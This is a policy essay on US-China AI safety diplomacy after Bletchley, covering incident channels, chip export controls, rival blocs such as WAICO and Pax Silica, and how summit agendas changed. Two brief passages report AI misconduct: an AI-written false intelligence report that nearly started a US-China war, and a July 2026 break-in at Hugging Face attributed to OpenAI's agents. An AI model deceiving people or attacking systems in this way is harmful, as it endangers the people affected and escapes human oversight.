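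US-China talks on AI resumed after Xi visited the White House in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government spoke of continuing a dialogue on AI and preventing its misuse. The plans contained no means of verification or enforcement.

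Trump and Xi met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the summit's pledges on such matters as only symbolic.

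The length of the delay depends on when the two governments could first have agreed. They lost 28 months if they could have set up the incident channel in Geneva, but only four if it became possible when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The dates are certain, but deciding which one to count from requires a counterfactual judgment.

Some evidence supports the later starting point. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), published at the time of the Beijing visit, called 2026 "a much better time than 2024" for such diplomacy. The research group Concordia AI counted roughly 60 per cent more Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, The Korea Times reports. Even so, only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. In 2024 Chinese testers would presumably have had less to share.

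Neither a 28-month delay nor a four-month one can be attributed to who was invited to Bletchley. China and the United States held talks in Geneva only six months after that summit, and nothing in the testing agreement stopped them from continuing. They also had unofficial contacts throughout. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, an American participant discussed seven years of such talks on AI and national security. A rejected Chinese request to join the network would be much stronger evidence that exclusion caused delay, but none of these writers mentions one.

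#### Chips and mistrust

American export controls are a more obvious cause. Washington first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, a year before Bletchley. In *China's AI Diplomacy Is Working* (*Foreign Affairs*, November 2026), Daniel Remler argues that no dialogue about AI risk can be separated from the rivalry between the two countries. Remler, now at CNAS, coordinated AI policy in a State Department envoy's office from 2023 to 2025. According to Arab 48's *تقرير* (2026), an Arabic news summary of the essay, he thinks Beijing used the international safety discussions and its talks with Washington to present the export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation.

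If Remler is right, admitting China to the network in 2024 might have given it another place to complain about chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, a former official who led American policy on AI and China, says he expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and wants Washington to combine narrow talks with the greatest possible pressure on chips. Both men worked on the policies whose effects they are judging, so they have reason to favour an explanation centred on China's conduct. But the controls and China's objections to them are documented.

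After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a writer in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that chip controls do burden China, but that tightening them further now brings smaller returns and does more damage to trust between the United States and China. Officials who want both the tightest controls and shared incident reports may have to accept less of one.

The two governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Chan argues that Chinese companies, short of computing power, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off and see little reason to slow down for it. Samm Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (roughly, "What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), thinks Western commentators exaggerate the difference. She points to a September 2026 report, linked to China's internet regulator, that a reader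 might take for an American or European document. It warns of attacks on power and transport systems and of catastrophic loss of control.

These accounts are compatible, because officials in Beijing can take the dangers seriously and still distrust the proposed remedy. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues that China will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks told Fox News "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Inviting China to join a testing network in 2024 would not have removed either objection.

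Developers may have contributed to this mistrust more by talking about a race than by how they defined risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies warned of Chinese competition to argue against regulation, from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to a newspaper advertisement by the head of Scale AI telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The article argues that the race narrative misrepresents China's priorities and undermines cooperation. Even without these warnings, however, export controls and military rivalry would have given Washington reasons for suspicion.

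#### What an earlier channel could have done

An incident channel can be useful between governments that distrust each other. War on the Rocks compares the plan to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation, and President Obama used a later version in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The article also says that in the spring of 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. If that is right, a channel already in place might have let one government check the report with the other.

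The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to what the institutes study. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether it faced an American operation or a test gone wrong. Schaefer doubts that China would share information as readily if the roles were reversed. Judging by its handling of Covid-19, she expects that after a major incident Beijing would close itself off before sharing what had happened.

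Both presidential understandings, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on military decisions in 2026, concern armed forces. The early definition and the network's joint tests both left out military AI, so China's membership of the network would not have produced either understanding sooner. It might have made it harder to keep leaving the subject out if Chinese officials had wanted to discuss it in a forum of civilian testers, which is doubtful.

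### Rival blocs

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the main evidence offered for the claim that exclusion divided the world. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By November 2026 it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Most members were from the Global South. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea stayed out.

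WAICO offers its members benefits that the institutes' network does not. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union, according to *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*, an article from Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. In its draft export controls on new AI models, announced in October 2026, China also promises to help members build their AI capacity. Remler infers that members may also get easier access to models that China restricts for everyone else.

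WAICO's membership is consistent with the exclusion explanation, but older alignments would produce much the same split. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration but had no part in the testing agreement or the network, and both joined WAICO. Japan and South Korea were included from the beginning and did not join WAICO. KBC also reports that many governments in the Global South feel they have had little influence over rules that will affect their economies. However, Japan and South Korea are American allies, and Brazil belongs with China to the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

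The order of events is a bigger difficulty, because China presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which contains the main elements of its later diplomacy, in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit opened and before anyone excluded China from the testing talks. Arindrajit Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes a broader shift in Beijing's diplomacy from building infrastructure and technical standards to remaking norms and institutions. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes a strategy of spreading Chinese open-weight models, widening cooperation networks, and setting up institutions that China leads. A government with those aims had reason to create WAICO whatever happened at Bletchley.

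Exclusion probably helped China win support for its strategy, though it didn't give China that strategy. Remler comes close to conceding this when he urges Washington to offer developing countries access and investment along with safety commitments they can verify. Without such incentives, he warns, price and easy access could decide the contest, and China has the advantage on both. This more modest claim also rests on a counterfactual, because no one can identify when a country such as Indonesia would have chosen differently.

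Pax Silica, the American-led group, is weaker evidence of a backlash. It dates from December 2025 and had 26 signatories by November 2026, when ten core partners issued the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and computing for AI and to reduce dependence on China. *China's maritime playbook for AI* (Browne, 2026) describes it as an alignment dominated by advanced economies. Its members were responding to China's hold on raw materials, which inviting more parties to a safety summit would not have changed. China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard.

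The two groups are also less separate than the word "blocs" suggests. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. Singapore, which led the network's tests in ten languages, also signed the declaration and is trying to make American and Chinese systems work together. These countries could pass test methods or incident reports between the two sides if both allowed it.

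### Did the narrow start turn the summits away from safety?

Each summit after Bletchley gave less prominence to safety. According to the backlash claim, governments and campaigners who disliked Bletchley's narrow agenda pushed later summits away from it.

France had started rebranding its Paris meeting as an "AI Action Summit" by July 2024. That October, Araujo and colleagues attributed the new name to France's interest in innovation, and suggested that a wave of institutes emphasizing AI's benefits more might appeal to more countries, especially developing ones. The new theme predates Trump's election win that November, so the 2025 change of government in Washington cannot explain it. The change of government much better explains why the United States refused to sign the summit's result, and why Trump could tell the Shenzhen summit two years later that he opposed "any form of globalist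 regulation".

National interest is enough to explain the French choice. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and earlier hosts had also followed their own priorities. The same applies to India. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that people there accepted that safety mattered but were thinking first about AI in health, education and farming. These priorities existed whether or not India had a part in the Bletchley testing agreement. A broader agenda in 2023 might have included them alongside frontier safety, leaving later hosts with less to add.

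As the summits broadened their agendas, the British and American institutes dropped some of their work on bias, jobs and public services and concentrated on security. Complaints about Bletchley's narrowness can't easily explain both changes, because they should have led the institutes to take on more of that work. The summits broadened because new hosts had new interests, while the institutes narrowed their focus because their own governments did.

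French planning papers from the first half of 2024 could settle part of the question. A memo recommending a new theme because poorer countries or unions had felt shut out of Bletchley would be direct evidence of a backlash. Without such a memo, the claim depends on a motive that nobody has documented, although the sequence of summits is well documented.

### Did the small start speed things up?

The dates favor the argument that leaving parties out let joint safety work move quickly. The British and American institutes appeared in the same month as the Bletchley summit. Britain signed a testing partnership with the United States in April 2024 and one with Canada in May. In August the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. By December the American and British institutes had jointly tested models from both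 companies.

Much of this did not need a small summit, however. A small group can save time only where its members have to agree on something, and a government can set up its own institute without asking anyone. Britain funded its taskforce in April 2023, before it announced a summit. Inviting the TUC or letting China into the testing session would not have stopped ministers from hiring researchers in London.

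Arrangements of that kind can at least be compared:

| Arrangement | Proposed | First result | Time taken | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | 10 members |
| *International AI Safety Report* | November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024; first full edition, January 2025 | 6 and 15 months | Governments at Bletchley |
| WAICO | July 2025 | Founding agreement, July 2026 | 12 months | 29 founders |
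| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 months | UN members |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Law in force, August 2024 | 39 months | 27 member states and the European Parliament |

Smaller groups were generally faster, but they were also attempting easier tasks. The network's members promised to compare methods, and any of them could leave. The EU was writing a law, and its AI Office can now demand information from developers and penalise them, powers that no first-wave institute has. WAICO's founders produced a formal organisation in a year despite their number, perhaps because one of them did most of the drafting. Governments took most of the UN panel's 21 months to create it and choose its members. Its experts, who could draw on the earlier safety report, then wrote their first report quickly.

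Kenya's admission provides limited evidence on whether widening the group slows it down. The members still presented their first joint test at the network's first meeting, and their next exercise included Kiswahili. China would have been much harder to include, since several members were restricting its access to chips at the time.
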